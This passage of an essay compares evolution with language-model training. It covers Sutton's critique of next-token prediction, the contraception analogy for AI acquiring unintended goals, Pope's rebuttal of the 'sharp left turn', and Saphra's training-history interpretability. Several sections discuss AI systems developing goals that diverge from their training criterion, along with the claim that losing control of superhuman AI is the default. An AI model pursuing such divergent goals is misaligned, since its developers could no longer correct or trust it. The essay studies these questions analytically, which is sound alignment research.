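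Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that predicting text is the wrong kind of task. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He says a goal has to concern the world, which next-token prediction does not: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In his view, a model learns what a person would say in a situation but not what would happen if it acted, and nothing during a conversation establishes whether its reply was right.

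Patel answered that a next-token prediction can be checked against the true token, and that the model adjusts when that token is unexpected. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it the model's own action rather than the world's response to that action. Patel seems to be right about training, because the text contains the actual next token and the weights change when the model gave it a low probability. Sutton's description fits the finished model better, since its weights usually stay fixed however a user responds.

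His point about influence is harder to answer, and it identifies a real difference between pretraining and evolution. A beaver's dam changes the stream, and the resulting pond affects the beaver's chances of raising young. Under teacher forcing, a model's predictions during pretraining don't change the text it is given next.

A model can still learn something about consequences from text. Text often reports an action and then its result, as in the write-up of a laboratory experiment, and a model that has learned some chemistry will predict the result better. The Othello network developed a usable representation of the board without choosing a move in training. But such knowledge is limited to what people have written down, and a model first encounters the results of its own outputs during reinforcement learning in post-training.

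The two men also disagreed about how animals and people learn. Sutton said that no basic form of animal learning uses examples of the correct action, and that squirrels learn without schooling. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people in the Arctic couldn't have worked out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, and had to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error.

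Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn by being given the correct action. He disagrees about learning from scratch, because a foal that moved its muscles at random would not get very far. Supporters of Sutton's approach can point to AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed for this to settle the matter. Sutton does not dismiss language models entirely, and says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

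### Contraception and the inference to goals

Some researchers use evolution to argue about what goals AI systems will have. Selection favoured human ancestors who left more copies of their genes, yet people invented contraception. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the more general worry that a training process might produce a system with goals of its own, which could differ from the criterion used to train it.

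Yudkowsky and Soares develop the human example in *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to their 2025 book. People want sex, status, friendship and families. In the past these wants usually led to more surviving children, so selection favoured them without producing a separate desire to spread genes. Once contraception let people have sex without having children, many chose to. Births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would pay to donate sperm, but sperm banks have to pay their donors.

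They use a thought experiment to answer the obvious objection that most people do want children. In it, a safe treatment replaces all of a child's DNA with different molecules and protects the child from every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually choose it. If so, those parents care about their children, and genes mattered only because, until now, children have always carried their parents' genes.

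Others see the same history as a success for evolution, as the title of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* suggests. There are about 8 billion people, far more than there are of any other ape. The two readings are compatible, because population size measures how well human behaviour has spread genes so far, while Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about motives.

The example does establish that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that pursues another. A single case is enough for that. For base models the conclusion seems right, almost trivially. A model that really pursued a low loss would have a reason to write text that is easy to predict, such as the same sentence over and over. Pretraining gives it no reason to do so, since its predictions never affect the text it has to predict. (Base models do fall into loops, but always choosing very probable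 tokens is enough to explain that.)

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness would eventually find some substitute for kindness that no human would want. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in the book that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their argument requires the gap between selection and goals to be likely in AI systems, not just possible, and whether it is likely depends on why it occurred in people.

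### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the sharp left turn in human evolution occurred for reasons that don't apply to AI. Evolution changed genes, which built brains that learned from their own internal rewards. When a person died, most of that learning disappeared, and selection then made one small adjustment to the genes. In language model training, by contrast, gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the output, and developers keep the result.

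On this view, contraception is not a case of a trained system behaving differently in new surroundings, because each person's brain learns from the start in the world where that person lives. Pope describes ancient and modern humans as different "training runs" of similar systems, and thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI training than evolution is.

He gives a similar explanation for the sudden growth of human abilities. Some researchers expect AI to make a comparable jump, which they call a sharp left turn, and fear that methods for keeping AI safe will then fail. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. If culture passes on just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Human abilities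 grew suddenly when people became able to pass on learning that had previously been lost. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already put most of their computing power into training the model itself. Pope does think AI progress could speed up abruptly if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

The explanation of contraception is convincing as far as pretraining goes, because there is no separate learner with its own rewards between the loss and the weights. The account of culture is too simple, since songbirds learn their songs from adults and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching older ones. Humans must have passed on learning more faithfully, or built on it more, and that difference needs its own explanation.

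Current assistants are also somewhat closer to the two-level picture than the models of 2023 were. Patel compares in-context learning to learning within a lifetime, because gradient descent produced the ability but does not carry out the learning. An assistant that reasons for thousands of tokens can discover something, use it, and then lose it when the conversation ends. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward the outcome of such reasoning. This makes Pope's claim that the two cases have nothing in common harder to defend, although it does not reproduce his factor of a billion.

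### Analogy as evidence

To explain why he would leave evolution out altogether, Pope imagines a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators find that insane space clowns run the company and used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this, because a failure gives people no further reason to worry once they know its cause and know that the cause is absent from their own case.

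A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a written dialogue about AI risk, defends the comparison by arguing that human evolution is the only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence inside it. The character accepts that evolution differs from gradient descent but considers the differences irrelevant to the lesson.

The disagreement is about how likely it is that the two processes share the relevant cause. Suppose someone thinks, before considering evolution, that there is a 30% chance that a trained system will have goals its developers didn't intend, and that the chance would be 90% if the cause that operated in humans also operated in training. If the cause is equally likely to be shared or not, the estimate becomes

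0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

If there is only a 10% chance that it is shared, the estimate is 0.36, barely above the starting estimate. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an example isn't strong evidence just because it is the only one. Its strength depends on evidence about the cause, which researchers can look for directly in trained models.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, uses evolution in a way that avoids much of this dispute. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts a saying of the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent. Biologists explain some organs by an animal's ancestry, and she thinks researchers should explain parts of a network by its training history. For instance, in networks that classify images, some neurons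 respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. The networks did better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Saphra compares them to vestigial organs.

She also describes a language model that predicted hidden words, in which an internal structure formed just before the model improved sharply at difficult grammar. The timing suggests that the structure made the improvement possible, though something else could have caused both. Comparing many training runs that differ only in their random starting weights helps test this, because if the structure contributes to the ability, the two should tend to appear together across runs. Her earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, uses training history to argue that some language models build sentences up from phrases. These models learn relations between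 nearby words first, and they learn relations between distant words more easily when those relations can connect short phrases the models already handle.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose testing whether training has given models something like a universal grammar. If it has, a model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data and struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share. A model that had only learned the common patterns of many languages would probably do the same, so this test could not show whether training is closer to evolution or to learning.
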